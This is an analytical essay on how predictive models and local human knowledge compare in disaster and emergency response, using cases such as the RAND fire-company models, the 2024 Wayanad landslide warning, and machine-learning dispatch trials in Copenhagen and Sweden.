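SAPEA concludes that AI works best on standardised tasks with plenty of data, in disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts that happen often and in similar settings. It finds AI poorly suited to new situations, highly varied contexts and decisions that trade one value against another. A flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology, sensor coverage or historical records. The working group reviewed existing literature in less than six months and chose not to rate individual tools, so these conclusions are judgements about types of task rather than test results.

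The patterns a model has learned hold only as long as new events come from the same distribution as the events it was trained on. Severe disasters are rare, so the training data contain few of them. The changing climate is also shifting the distribution, and people change it further when they build levees or respond to a crisis. The problem is particularly bad for earthquake models. One Concern surveyed thousands of buildings after earthquakes in Indonesia, Mexico and Alaska, but experts told The New York Times that building methods and ground conditions there often differ from those in the West Coast cities that were its customers.

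A model working outside the range of its training data may give no sign of it, which makes this cause hard to spot from a screen. SAPEA warns that current models can be overconfident, especially when a shift in the data has caused errors. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if such predictions come true about nine times in ten, and checking this on ordinary storms does not establish it for an extraordinary one. If someone with thirty years' experience tells a coordinator "I've never seen the creek like this," the coordinator has some reason to suspect that the training data do not cover tonight's conditions either.

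Researchers have made progress on this problem. SAPEA cites work in which AI models predicted rare and extreme tropical cyclones, and it recommends building physical knowledge, such as cause and effect, into the models. It also suggests running a learned model alongside a conventional physics-based one, since physics-based models often perform better on events beyond the historical record. If the two models disagree about the creek, the coordinator has a warning that one may be wrong, even without the volunteer.

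### New York's fire companies and the wrong target

An accurate prediction can still mislead if it is about the wrong thing. SAPEA gives the example of satellite images, which show how far a flood extends but not how many people it has cut off from safe drinking water. In New York, a dispute over whether models predicted the right thing has gone on for half a century. Those models were mathematical formulas and simulations from around 1970, without machine learning, so the dispute is evidence about choosing what to predict, not about how well AI predicts.

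Fire alarms in New York City doubled between 1964 and 1970. On a summer evening in the Bronx, about half the fire companies were typically already out on calls. The city brought in RAND in 1968 to help it use its companies better. One obvious aim was reducing deaths and damage, but those are hard to model for a single firehouse because deadly fires are rare and have many causes. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed using internal measures of performance as proxies for the broader results. Travel time was a convenient proxy because a department can estimate it for every street.

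RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) used a region's area, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate and the time each alarm took. The reasoning behind models of this type is geometric. The alarm rate multiplied by the time per alarm gives the average number of companies that are out. The rest are free, and the distance to the nearest free one grows roughly with the square root of the area divided by their number:

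average distance ∝ √(area ÷ (companies − alarm rate × time per alarm))

Suppose a district has 20 fire companies and gets 12 alarms an hour, each of which occupies one company for half an hour. Six companies are then out and 14 are free. If the city closes two, 12 are free and, by the formula, the average distance rises by about 8%, which might seem acceptable. On an evening with 32 alarms an hour, 16 companies would be out, and the same closures would cut the free companies from four to two and raise the distance by about 41%. Crews who work those evenings will know about the larger increase, but a planner who looks only at the yearly average will miss it.

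In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies, permanently moved seven others and began initially sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project's own account, these changes saved over $5 million a year, reduced the companies' workload and distributed the companies more fairly. More closures followed as the city ran out of money.

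Critics blame the models for far more than longer drives. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) attribute the fires that consumed much of the South Bronx largely to service cuts recommended by RAND and the federal housing department. The journalist Joe Flood made a similar case in *The Fires* (2010).

The modellers replied to the Wallaces in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1980). They objected that the Wallaces had used a reply to a paper that barely mentioned New York to repeat allegations they had been making for more than three years. RAND had also examined whether distance was a sensible thing to measure. Its *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared the damage from 115,000 fires in New York buildings with the distance the first company travelled. It estimated that 3–7% of the fires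 were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company, so a shorter drive could not have prevented that.

Wolfe, evidently a relative of the fire chief who made the cuts, gives a longer defence in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a rebuttal of Flood's book. She argues that RAND supplied tools and took no part in the decisions, and that poverty and social upheaval drove the fires. She adds that satellite positioning data have since confirmed RAND's work on response times, and that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977.

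Wolfe argues persuasively that the closures alone cannot explain the fires, since alarms were already rising sharply before 1972. RAND said only that the changes rested "partially" on its travel-time analysis. Her other points are weaker. Positioning data can confirm the formula's travel-time predictions, but the dispute is over whether travel time was a good enough guide to what a neighbourhood would lose. Her count for the Bronx begins in 1965, so it includes the expansion of the late 1960s, and there could still have been a net loss after 1972. Nobody can tell from these figures how many buildings would have survived if the companies had stayed open.

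The department has at least once found a simple way to correct for a narrow target. It listed possible closures from the companies that made the fewest runs and whose loss would add least to predicted response times, then sent the list to senior chiefs and borough commanders. They took a company off if the data had missed its importance, for instance because it stood near a large hospital or natural gas tanks. They could do this without disputing the predicted travel times, because they knew what was in the area each company served. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, a web discussion of Flood's work, quotes his account of the process.

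Some targets are harder to check than travel time because nobody can observe them directly. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking districts of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. One used an index based on theory, and the other used a statistical method that drew its weights from the data. Both used the same datasets, yet many of the districts ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other. No later flood or drought would show which ranking was correct, because the meaning of "vulnerable" depends on what the designers decided to count. If a local official says that such a ranking is wrong about her district, the coordinator should find out what went into the score before asking for better data.

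### When the quarrel is about cost

Manzini and his colleagues worried about the harm that wrong labels on their damage maps could do. The emergency managers they spoke to were much less worried about errors and were thinking instead about a day without any map. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that practitioners in structured tabletop exercises in Florida were open to working with 50% accuracy if they could have the results within a day.

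Fifty per cent accuracy is twice what random guessing would achieve with four damage categories, and a label that is one category out may still send an inspector to the right street. Whether that accuracy is acceptable also depends on how people use the map. An error usually means a wasted drive or a late visit when they use it to choose which streets to inspect first, but it could leave someone under a collapsed house when they use it to rule out streets to search. Practitioners gave the 50 per cent figure in exercises rather than a real emergency, and residents of the mislabelled houses might have set a different one.

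A stronger model could make fewer errors, but it could not determine how many are tolerable. SAPEA advises against leaving any such trade-offs to AI, because the values involved are hard to formalise and people have to negotiate them.

In the creek case, the coordinator can test for this cause by asking the volunteer for a probability and comparing it with the model's. Suppose the flood model gives a one in ten chance of water over the road, and the volunteer, when pressed, says about the same. The county and the volunteer then disagree about how likely flooding must be to justify waking people. The county set its threshold for a "high" rating to avoid needless evacuations, while the volunteer is thinking of forty households with one road out. A survey of the culvert would not resolve that disagreement.

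## How a local warning reaches the coordinator, or fails to

In the creek case, the coordinator can question the volunteer because the volunteer phoned her. Many local warnings never reach the coordinator. Someone has to notice the danger, report it through a channel that reaches her, be considered credible enough to act on, and be heard while there is still time to move people. If any of these steps fails, the coordinator sees only the forecast and may never learn that anyone disagreed with it.

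The volunteer might post her warning in a chat group that the coordinator muted months ago. She might reach a duty officer who is allowed to log river levels only from the water authority. Or he might log her call, but the coordinator might not read the log until morning. Neither a more accurate flood model nor a more knowledgeable volunteer would fix these problems.

All of these steps came into question after a landslide in the Indian district of Wayanad on 30 July 2024. A local research centre had warned of it about 16 hours earlier in a chat group that included the district's most senior official.

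### Sixteen hours in Wayanad

Wayanad is a hilly district in the southern state of Kerala. The Hume Centre for Ecology and Wildlife Biology, an independent organisation based there, collects readings from a network of mostly manual rain gauges and posts the results in a WhatsApp group it set up. The group's members include senior district officials and the collector, the civil servant who runs the district, according to *Hume Centre warnings 'illegitimate', meant to be 'discouraged'*, a report by the Kerala news site Onmanorama.

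The Geological Survey of India (GSI), the national agency for landslides, was testing its own forecast. It described its bulletins in an email to Onmanorama (2024). The weather alerts in the timeline come from The Hindu's *What early warning did Kerala have before Wayanad disaster?* (2024). *Documenting the Most Disastrous Landslide of 30th July 2024 Wayanad, India*, by Yunus, Sajinkumar and colleagues, gives the times of the slides.

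| Time in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | GSI starts a daily experimental landslide bulletin for Wayanad |
| 28 July | The Hume Centre's gauge at Puthumala, the nearest to the village of Mundakkai, records 200 mm of rain. GSI's forecasting system is down |
| Night of 28–29 July | The same gauge records another 130 mm |
| 29 July, 9 a.m. | The Hume Centre posts a landslide warning in the WhatsApp group |
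| 29 July, 2 p.m. | GSI's bulletin gives a "low" possibility of landslides |
| 29 July | The India Meteorological Department has an orange alert, its second highest, for very heavy rain in isolated parts of Kerala |
| 30 July, about 1 a.m. | The first slide comes down, and a second follows at about 4 a.m. |
| 30 July, 1.10 p.m. | The Meteorological Department issues a red alert |

Yunus and colleagues, who include scientists from GSI and the state disaster authority, report 239 dead and 59 missing. *Wayanad Landslides 2024* (Faris, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by four universities, gives more than 400 deaths.

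The Hume Centre put the danger level at about 600 mm of rain and had measured 330 mm when it sent its warning, so it was assuming the rain would continue. The two-day total at Puthumala reached 572 mm, and a warning held until the gauge showed 600 mm would have come too late.

At nine that morning, officials had no recent GSI forecast to compare with the warning. GSI had issued nothing the day before, so its latest bulletin was nearly two days old. Five hours later it published a new one that disagreed with the warning, and an official who saw both had about 11 hours to choose between them before the first slide. GSI told Onmanorama that it had forecast a "moderate" possibility for the affected subdistrict on 30 July. If GSI dated its bulletins by the day of issue, that forecast came out about 13 hours after the first slide.

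The weather alerts were too broad to guide evacuation. World Weather Attribution judged in *Landslide triggering rainfall made more intense by human-induced climate change* (2024) that the Meteorological Department had forecast the extreme rain well, but only for the state as a whole, so the warning did not show which places to evacuate. Yunus and colleagues wrote instead that the forecasting systems had failed to predict such extreme rain. Both can be right, because World Weather Attribution was studying northern Kerala, where it put the day's rain at 140 mm, while single gauges near the slide recorded over 570 mm in two days.

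### What kind of model gave "low"

Faris and colleagues describe the GSI model as a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, but the agency's own accounts suggest something simpler. If Faris and colleagues are right, Wayanad would be a case of a learned model missing a disaster that local people saw coming.

A GSI spokesperson, quoted in ThePrint's *Wayanad landslide forecast bulletins experimental* (2024), said the forecasts used rainfall predictions from two national weather agencies to prepare landslide thresholds. This matches the prototype that GSI took over from LANDSLIP, a project with Indian, British and Italian partners. LANDSLIP's *Landslide Forecasting* (2022) explains how the prototype works. For each past landslide with good enough records, researchers worked out how long the rain had lasted (D, in hours) and how much had fallen in total (E,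 in millimetres). They then fitted a curve, a power law, of the form

E = α × D^γ

and set it so that only 5% of the rains that had caused landslides lay below it. They drew similar curves for other percentages. Each day, the model takes the rain predicted for the next 24, 48 and 72 hours and finds where it would fall among these curves. Roughly speaking, a score of 30% means that the predicted rain is heavier than 30% of the rains that set off landslides in the past. The model keeps the highest of the three scores. GSI staff read it alongside a map of susceptible slopes and, following a written procedure, choose one of four levels from "low" to "very high".

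The method learns from past data only in that someone fits a curve to them, and people make the final decision. LANDSLIP built it for two other districts, Darjeeling and the Nilgiris, so its use in Wayanad is an inference, though a fairly safe one. India's Ministry of Earth Sciences (2021) told parliament that LANDSLIP was handing over its tools to GSI so that GSI could do the same in other states. In July 2025, GSI's head was still describing an AI-based forecasting model as ongoing research, according to The Hitavada's *GSI plans to use AI to develop robust landslide forecasting model*.

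Wayanad is therefore weak evidence about machine learning. But a learned model could easily have made the same mistake, because the error probably began with the rainfall forecast. Faris and colleagues report that the forecast was for less than 200 mm, about a third of what fell. Any model that used that forecast would have been assessing a much milder storm. The Hume Centre had the advantage of measuring rain that had already fallen a few kilometres from the slope.

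The bulletin also had a narrower scope than the word "low" suggests. According to the notes printed on the prototype, reproduced in LANDSLIP's companion guide *The Landslide Forecast Bulletin*, the forecast covers only shallow landslides caused by rain and will probably miss local cloudbursts, and landslides may still occur at low forecast levels. Each subdistrict gets a single level. Yunus and colleagues found that in Wayanad a mass of rock slid along a crack that had opened after a smaller landslide in 2020 and had widened since. Rain triggered the slide, but it was hardly the shallow kind that the method was built to predict.

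Thresholds also need local records, and Wayanad had few. Even in Darjeeling, with almost six decades of rainfall data, LANDSLIP had only 84 usable cases of landslide-causing rain to draw its curve from. Bruce Malamud, who co-led the project, explained in Down To Earth's *Stemming the landslide* that researchers without enough data for a place borrow from similar regions. GSI wanted four to five monsoons of testing before public use, and the Wayanad bulletin had been running for five weeks. The bulletin went only to the state and district disaster authorities, who were supposed to report back on how well it matched events.

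Politicians still used the bulletin afterwards. India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that on 26 July the central government had warned Kerala of possible landslides. The Hindu checked the Meteorological Department's press release for that day and found no such warning. Kerala's chief minister responded with the "low possibility" bulletin. This was a fair answer to Shah's claim, but the bulletin was a poor reason for the district to have stayed calm, because the agency that produced it did not yet trust it.

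### A warning from nobody in particular

In November 2024 the district administration answered a freedom-of-information request about the Hume Centre's warning. It said its emergency operations centre had received no letter, email or phone call before the landslide, and no WhatsApp message on its official numbers. The Hume Centre was not authorised to issue alerts to the public or to the authorities. The administration also said that India's Disaster Management Act does not oblige officials to consider such warnings and is "meant to discourage" them.

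Onmanorama concedes that the first point is technically correct, because the centre had posted in its own group. A post in a large chat group is a weak way to deliver an urgent message, because nobody has to read it or reply, and the sender cannot tell whether the person who needs to act has seen it. A call to the district's emergency line would at least have reached someone on duty. Onmanorama (2025) reports that the centre also alerted "key persons" dealing with the situation, but does not name them. If those people took the calls on their own phones, both accounts could be true.

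A later report by Onmanorama complicates the denial. It states that someone alerted the district's emergency operations cell a day in advance, when rainfall in the landslide-prone areas passed 200 mm in 24 hours, and that the only result was a vague message on news channels late at night. The report does not identify who raised the alert or how it reached the cell. An investigator could quickly check this in the cell's call log.

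The legal argument also has some merit. If any group with a rain gauge could announce an evacuation, residents might get three contradictory instructions in one evening, and they would soon ignore them all. That risk is a good reason to control who speaks to the public, but a much weaker reason to ignore what an outsider tells the district, since an official can look into a report without endorsing it. The reply does not separate the two. It is also inconsistent with the state disaster authority's own practice. A climate scientist working for the government told Onmanorama that the authority ran workshops for amateur observers and had bought data from a private weather company.

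Officials did take some action. The state authority maintains that it sent volunteers to evacuate people from parts of Wayanad because it expected extreme rain. Faris and colleagues spoke to elected members of the village council who had driven around in their own vehicle asking people to leave. Neither account gives the number of people moved, so the extent of these efforts is unclear. It is also unclear whether anyone in the district office compared the bulletin with the Hume Centre's warning and chose the bulletin.

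### Neighbours who did not see it coming

Even a coordinator who had read the warning at five past nine would have had to persuade people to leave their homes. One council member told Faris and colleagues that "we had no official power to make them leave". Residents saw the members as neighbours with an opinion, and the members had no red alert to show them. Some families left but went home at night without telling anyone, and died there.

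Many residents thought they had good reasons to stay. They were used to heavy rain and to small landslides in the forest, which usually sent some mud down the river and were over by the next day. They looked for cracks in the ground or a rising river and saw neither. A man who lost seven relatives said he had begged them to come to his house, as they had done in earlier storms, but they told him nothing would happen.

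Local people were on both sides of this disagreement, so it was not simply a conflict between local knowledge and a distant agency. The Hume Centre expected a landslide because it had measured the rain and had mapped the district's dangerous slopes years before. Many of the people living below those slopes judged by experience and, in effect, agreed with the "low" bulletin. A coordinator who had phoned a few residents of Mundakkai that evening to check the warning might well have been reassured.

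The interviews have limits. The researchers held them between February and April 2025, at least six months after the event, and only the last round included survivors and bereaved families. People who left early and safely may have had less reason to talk. Still, the residents were describing their own misjudgement, which they had little motive to invent.

### The same channel, four years earlier

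The WhatsApp group had worked in 2020, when the Hume Centre posted an alert, the district administration took it seriously, and officials moved people out of Mundakkai. Onmanorama credits this with saving "innumerable lives". A landslide came down from the same source area that year, but Yunus and colleagues found the debris mostly stayed within the riverbanks, so the number saved may have been modest.

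The centre had no more legal standing in 2020 than in 2024. The 2020 warning seems to have worked because somebody in the administration read the message and was willing to act on it. An informal channel can be faster than an official one when the right person is paying attention, but it can fail when that person has been transferred, is on holiday or is having a busy night. The success of 2020 may even have done some harm if it led the centre to believe that posting in the group was enough.

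GSI had meanwhile set up an official channel for residents' readings in Darjeeling. Mongabay-India (2018) describes how trained villagers there measure rainfall and pass the readings to the administration. Because the agency set up the scheme, nobody had to argue during an emergency about whether to accept a villager's readings.

Wayanad made similar changes within months of the November letter. The district disaster authority installed 200 rain gauges with the Hume Centre's help and modelled a WhatsApp group on the centre's. C.K. Vishnudas, the centre's director, told The Week (2025) that he and his colleagues now had a place on a committee at the collector's office and had trained officials in the district's danger zones and rainfall thresholds. On wet days the collector led a meeting to review the readings place by place. Officials evacuated people three or four times that season. In Sugandhagiri,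 a tribal hamlet with two gauges in one square kilometre, residents asked to be moved once the rain passed 200 mm.

The centre's standing had changed more than its science. The gauges were closer together and some now reported every hour, but the reasoning was much the same as in 2024. Vishnudas has an interest in describing the arrangement as a success. The president of the elected district council complained to Onmanorama that the state authority had promised to pay for a larger network of up to 2,500 weather units and then failed to provide the money.

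Two features of the new system need watching. District officials told Onmanorama that they would declare an area landslide-prone, and begin precautions such as evacuation, once it had received more than 600 mm of continuous rain. Applied literally, that rule would not have triggered a declaration on 30 July 2024, when the gauge at Puthumala showed 572 mm and the one at Kalladi, used by Yunus and colleagues, showed 586 mm. The evacuations at 200 mm suggest that people are sensibly acting earlier. The officials also mentioned an "AI-powered" system that would analyse the readings and send warnings to village councils, but Onmanorama's report doesn't explain how it works. Even with a good system, the volunteers who read the gauges would become suppliers of data, and a volunteer who thought its output was wrong would still need someone to call.

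### Seven deaths at Kalladi

Even an official warning may not get people out of the way. On 7 July 2026 a slope collapsed at the construction site for a twin road tunnel at Kalladi, in the same district, killing seven people. Onmanorama's *What killed people in Wayanad?* (2026) reports that GSI's forecast for that day was green, its lowest level.

Senior officials from the public works department had visited the site on 25 June. The minutes of the meeting that followed record concern about soil piled up there and the need to remove it before it washed away. People with recognised authority had therefore noticed the hazard and reported it in writing 12 days before the collapse. The minutes also contain a clear instruction to halt all work if rainfall passed 250 mm. The site's weather station measured 226 mm in the 24 hours to 11.30 on the morning of the collapse, about half an hour after it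 happened. The rain never reached the limit, much as the rain two years before would not have triggered the 600 mm rule.

The cause is in dispute. The railway corporation in charge of the project blames a natural landslide set off by heavy rain, which it put at 240 mm. Other officials blame waterlogged soil that the builders had not packed properly, and one of them asked why the company had people there when work had stopped. If they are right, the green forecast did not cover this landslide. LANDSLIP's notes exclude landslides that human activity causes or influences, but a coordinator who looked only at the colour would not have known that.

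### How often was the Hume Centre wrong?

The warnings in 2020 and on 29 July 2024 were both right, but they are almost no evidence of the centre's false-alarm rate. Journalists looked for the 2024 message because hundreds of people had died, and they rarely report false alarms.

To judge how reliable the centre's warnings were, an official would need to know how many landslide warnings it had posted and how many landslides had followed. Vishnudas did not give The Week those numbers, and Onmanorama's reports do not contain them. Two correct warnings out of three since 2020 would be a remarkable record, but if the centre had posted sixty, it would be easier to understand officials who had stopped opening the messages, though they would still have been wrong to miss that night's warning. The three or four evacuations of 2025 would add to the count, but Vishnudas did not say whether the slopes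 above those homes then failed.

The warning also covered a larger area than the disaster did. Onmanorama lists seven danger zones that the centre named in 2024, and the debris flow struck three of them. To act on the warning, officials would have had to evacuate all seven zones in the rain before dark. By the next morning, people from the other four might have called it a false alarm. Praful Rao, who runs a landslide charity in the Darjeeling hills, raised the same problem with official forecasts, asking Down To Earth where everyone in a whole region was supposed to go.

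One night is also too little evidence to estimate the hit rate of GSI's model, though its "low" forecast was badly wrong. Regardless of anyone's accuracy, Wayanad shows that a warning with its reasons attached was available for 16 hours and that the district had no procedure requiring anyone to check it.

### Lismore, where the marks on the wall were too low

Both the official forecast and local experience proved inadequate in Lismore, a river town in northern New South Wales, Australia. The Wilsons River peaked at about 14.4 metres on 28 February 2022, roughly two metres above the previous record. Forecasters had predicted a much lower peak the evening before, and they raised their predictions overnight as the river rose. They relied on conventional river models and their own judgement, so Lismore, like Wayanad, is evidence about warnings and how they are passed on, but doesn't test machine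 learning.

Lismore floods often, and many residents knew how high the water had come in 1974 or in 2017. They lifted their belongings above those marks, and some stayed upstairs to look after them. Then the water rose past the marks, and people climbed into roof spaces or out onto the roofs. As in Tohoku, they had treated the worst flood they knew as the worst that could happen. Neighbours with small boats rescued many of them. Knowing the streets and who was likely to be trapped helped greatly in the rescue.

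Within weeks, the state government commissioned an independent inquiry led by Mary O'Kane, a scientist, and Michael Fuller, a former police commissioner. According to the NSW Government's *2022 NSW Flood Inquiry*, the inquiry held 144 meetings, received 1,494 submissions and made 28 recommendations, of which the government supported six in full and 22 in principle. Its terms of reference included the safety of "community first responders", in recognition that residents had carried out much of the response. A state parliamentary committee separately criticised the leadership and coordination of the State Emergency Service, the largely volunteer body in charge of flood response, and wanted it to make better use of local knowledge. Local volunteers had complained that control had moved too far from the towns they served.

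That complaint is plausible, and it concerns the same step that failed in Wayanad, where people close to the river or the slope lacked the standing to be heard. But a more local command would not necessarily have predicted 14.4 metres. Some residents may have expected it, though testimony from the following months cannot show how many. By then every witness knew the peak, and people who had been uneasy on the Sunday evening could easily remember having been sure.

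The Hume Centre's warning is better evidence on this point than submissions are, because the message is still in the group's history with its timestamp. If the coordinator in the creek case wants to know in five years whether her volunteer's warnings are reliable enough to justify waking forty households, someone has to start tonight to write down what the volunteer says and when, including on nights when the creek doesn't flood.

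## Who proves right when people and models disagree

Suppose the county had logged the volunteer's warnings for twenty years. On 200 nights she warned of a flood while the model rated the settlement as safe, and the road flooded on 10 of those nights. The local paper would have covered only the 10 floods, so its readers would believe that she was always right when she contradicted the model, although she was right 5% of the time.

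Famous disasters, including the landslide in Wayanad, are misleading evidence of who is usually right, because people remember them for the side that was right. The same is true of cases in which residents dismissed a correct forecast.

To compare people and models fairly, researchers need to include uneventful cases and check both against an outcome that neither controls. They also need to analyze the disagreements separately, because two sources that agree on 98 calls out of 100 will have almost the same overall record, even if one of them is right about both of the other calls. Few studies in emergency work meet all these conditions. The best come from dispatch rooms, where staff handle thousands of similar calls and researchers can find out from medical records how each one ended.

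### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, the caller can keep blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest, but usually only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains how. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a machine-learning model could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more cardiac arrests. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far in the call. Once that probability passed a set level, the model could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher was free to ignore.

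The trial covered calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed the alert to the dispatcher or withheld it. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to check which patients had arrested. After they excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where a bystander had started chest compressions before phoning, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

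Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not see it. If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap like this fairly often (P = .15). The alerts did not make dispatchers faster, as both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average. Dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of the calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without.

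The trial does not show that the alerts were useless. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so a gain that large was impossible. A benefit of two or three points would fit the results as well as none. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the measured difference.

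Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognized 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. The model raised false alerts on only 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest, but because only about one call in 150 involved an arrest, false alerts outnumbered true ones by more than four to one.

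Blomberg and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had heeded every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, the 22 and 32 that dispatchers missed in the two halves of the trial. The service would also have sent 1,519 more full responses, each with an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician, to people whose hearts had not stopped, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Most of the 4,283 false alerts would not have added a response, because they came on calls that received a full response anyway.

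By a rough count from these figures, heeding the alert would have changed what the dispatcher did in about 1,573 calls. The model was right in 54 of these conflicts (3.4%), and a dispatcher who ignored the alert was right in the rest. A service could still sensibly decide to follow the model, because a patient may die without chest compressions if the dispatcher ignores a correct alert, while responding to a false alert uses some fuel and crew time. The extra journeys would have added 2.7% to the city's urgent ambulance dispatches.

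The side that is usually wrong in a conflict may still be the one to follow if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. That depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm, on average, than waiting. The same reasoning can favour a local responder. If the volunteer is right about the creek one time in twenty when she contradicts the model, the coordinator might still be wise to wake the forty households, depending on how much harm a needless night in the school gymnasium would do them.

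The ratio of 28 to 1 is approximate. The 54 are arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, while the 1,519 are responses that the service did not send, and some of the 54 patients may have received an urgent ambulance for another reason. Recognising an arrest also does not always save the patient. About 30% of the patients in the trial regained a pulse, and fewer will have left hospital. If we assume, purely for illustration, that earlier recognition saved one patient in ten, the service would have to send about 280 extra responses for each life saved. A city whose ambulances are often all out might reasonably decide not to send them.

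The Copenhagen trial did not test what anyone knew about a particular street or family. The city's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics whose expertise is in handling emergency calls, for which they have six weeks' training. They also worked from the same conversations that the model analysed. The volunteer at the creek, by contrast, can see water that is not in the flood model's data.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers took so little notice of the alerts. She suggests too little training, a lack of trust in a tool that gave no explanation, and the large number of false alerts. The false alerts alone might be enough to explain it, since a dispatcher who has learned that four alerts in five are false has good reason to rely on her own judgment of the call.

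### Two patients and one ambulance

A Swedish trial came closer to measuring conflicts directly, and the model's advice changed what dispatchers did. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where two or more patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. A nurse had already judged all the patients low priority. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare them, and in a random half of cases the screen marked the patient a machine-learning model rated most at risk.

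The researchers measured who was sickest with the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature. Ambulance crews took these measurements without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the model's choice. The trial covered 1,245 such moments in two regions between 2021 and 2024.

Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the model's advice and 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, because many comparisons involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Without the advice, dispatchers therefore did only about seven percentage points better than chance, which reflects the difficulty of judging illness by telephone more than their ability.

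Dispatchers who saw the model's advice followed it in 80.9% of 660 cases and chose correctly in 68.3%. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the dispatchers would have been right in 72.2% if they had always followed the advice, a difference of about 26 cases. The dispatchers overrode the model in roughly 126 cases, so on these figures they made a net loss of about one correct choice for every five overrides.

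The result is fragile. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. They also warn that just changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could move the result above or below the usual threshold for statistical significance. They had not originally planned to estimate the 72.2% figure.

Before pressing the button, dispatchers in the trial left out any case where the circumstances already settled the choice, for instance if one patient was lying outdoors in the cold, already had a nurse at their side or was much closer to the ambulance. This removed the cases where a person was most likely to know something that the model did not. The trial therefore supports following the model when both have the same information, but it did not test whether dispatchers should override the model because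 of something like a blocked road.

Swedish dispatchers seem to have wanted the advice. The researchers had to discard 350 comparisons because someone had rerun them before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 were first assigned to the group that saw no advice, which suggests that some dispatchers reran them hoping to get it. Unlike the Copenhagen alert, the tool responded to a request the dispatcher had just made.

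### Strokes on the telephone

Strokes are harder than cardiac arrests to recognise in a call, and the models do relatively better on them. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, ran a model on 344,030 recorded calls made in 2021 to Copenhagen's medical helpline, a service for less urgent problems; 757 of the calls were strokes. The model recognised 63.0% of the strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers, and 24.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 17.1% of theirs. At these rates, it would have found about 78 more strokes with about 500 fewer false alarms.

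When the researchers checked which words had most influenced the model, "ambulance" ranked first. Callers to this helpline seldom need one, so the word often meant that the call-taker had already recognised an emergency. The model had partly learned to copy the call-takers' judgement. It would probably lose some of its lead over them on calls where they suspected nothing, which are the calls where a second opinion would help most.

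Nobody acted on the model's output in this study, and several of the researchers worked for Corti, a Copenhagen company that develops this kind of software. Wenstrup and colleagues report that the cardiac-arrest model has since gone into daily use in Copenhagen, despite the trial's result.

In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) ran a model on calls that operators in Norway had misjudged. The model caught 9 of 14 strokes that operators in Bergen had missed. Of 41 calls that operators had wrongly treated as strokes, it corrected 9 and repeated the error on the other 32. The researchers rightly call this part of their work exploratory because, as with a list of famous disasters, the cases were selected for their errors, so the comparison could not favor the operators.

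The model did less well on the full set of calls, wrongly flagging about a fifth of those that were not strokes. The Bergen centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year, so without further tuning the model might produce around 10,000 false alerts annually.

The evidence is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. The reviewers rated one trial at high risk of bias, had some concerns about the other, and found no consistent improvement in dispatch across the two. Eleven studies built a model and tested it only on data from the same source. If a vendor quotes a hit rate from one of those eleven, a coordinator has no evidence yet that it would hold in her county.

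### Hurricane forecasters and their models

Weather forecasters have been correcting model output for decades, and the US National Hurricane Center records how accurate its forecasts are, which most emergency agencies do not do. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters compare the available models and issue an official forecast of the storm's position and strength for up to five days ahead. After the season, staff check each forecast against what the storm did, whether or not it reached land.

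They measure track error as the distance between the forecast position and the real one. To allow for easy and difficult storms, they turn it into a skill score:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a baseline, a simple statistical formula that uses the storm's present motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 56, the skill is 72%. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives 72% as the skill of the official two-day forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025.

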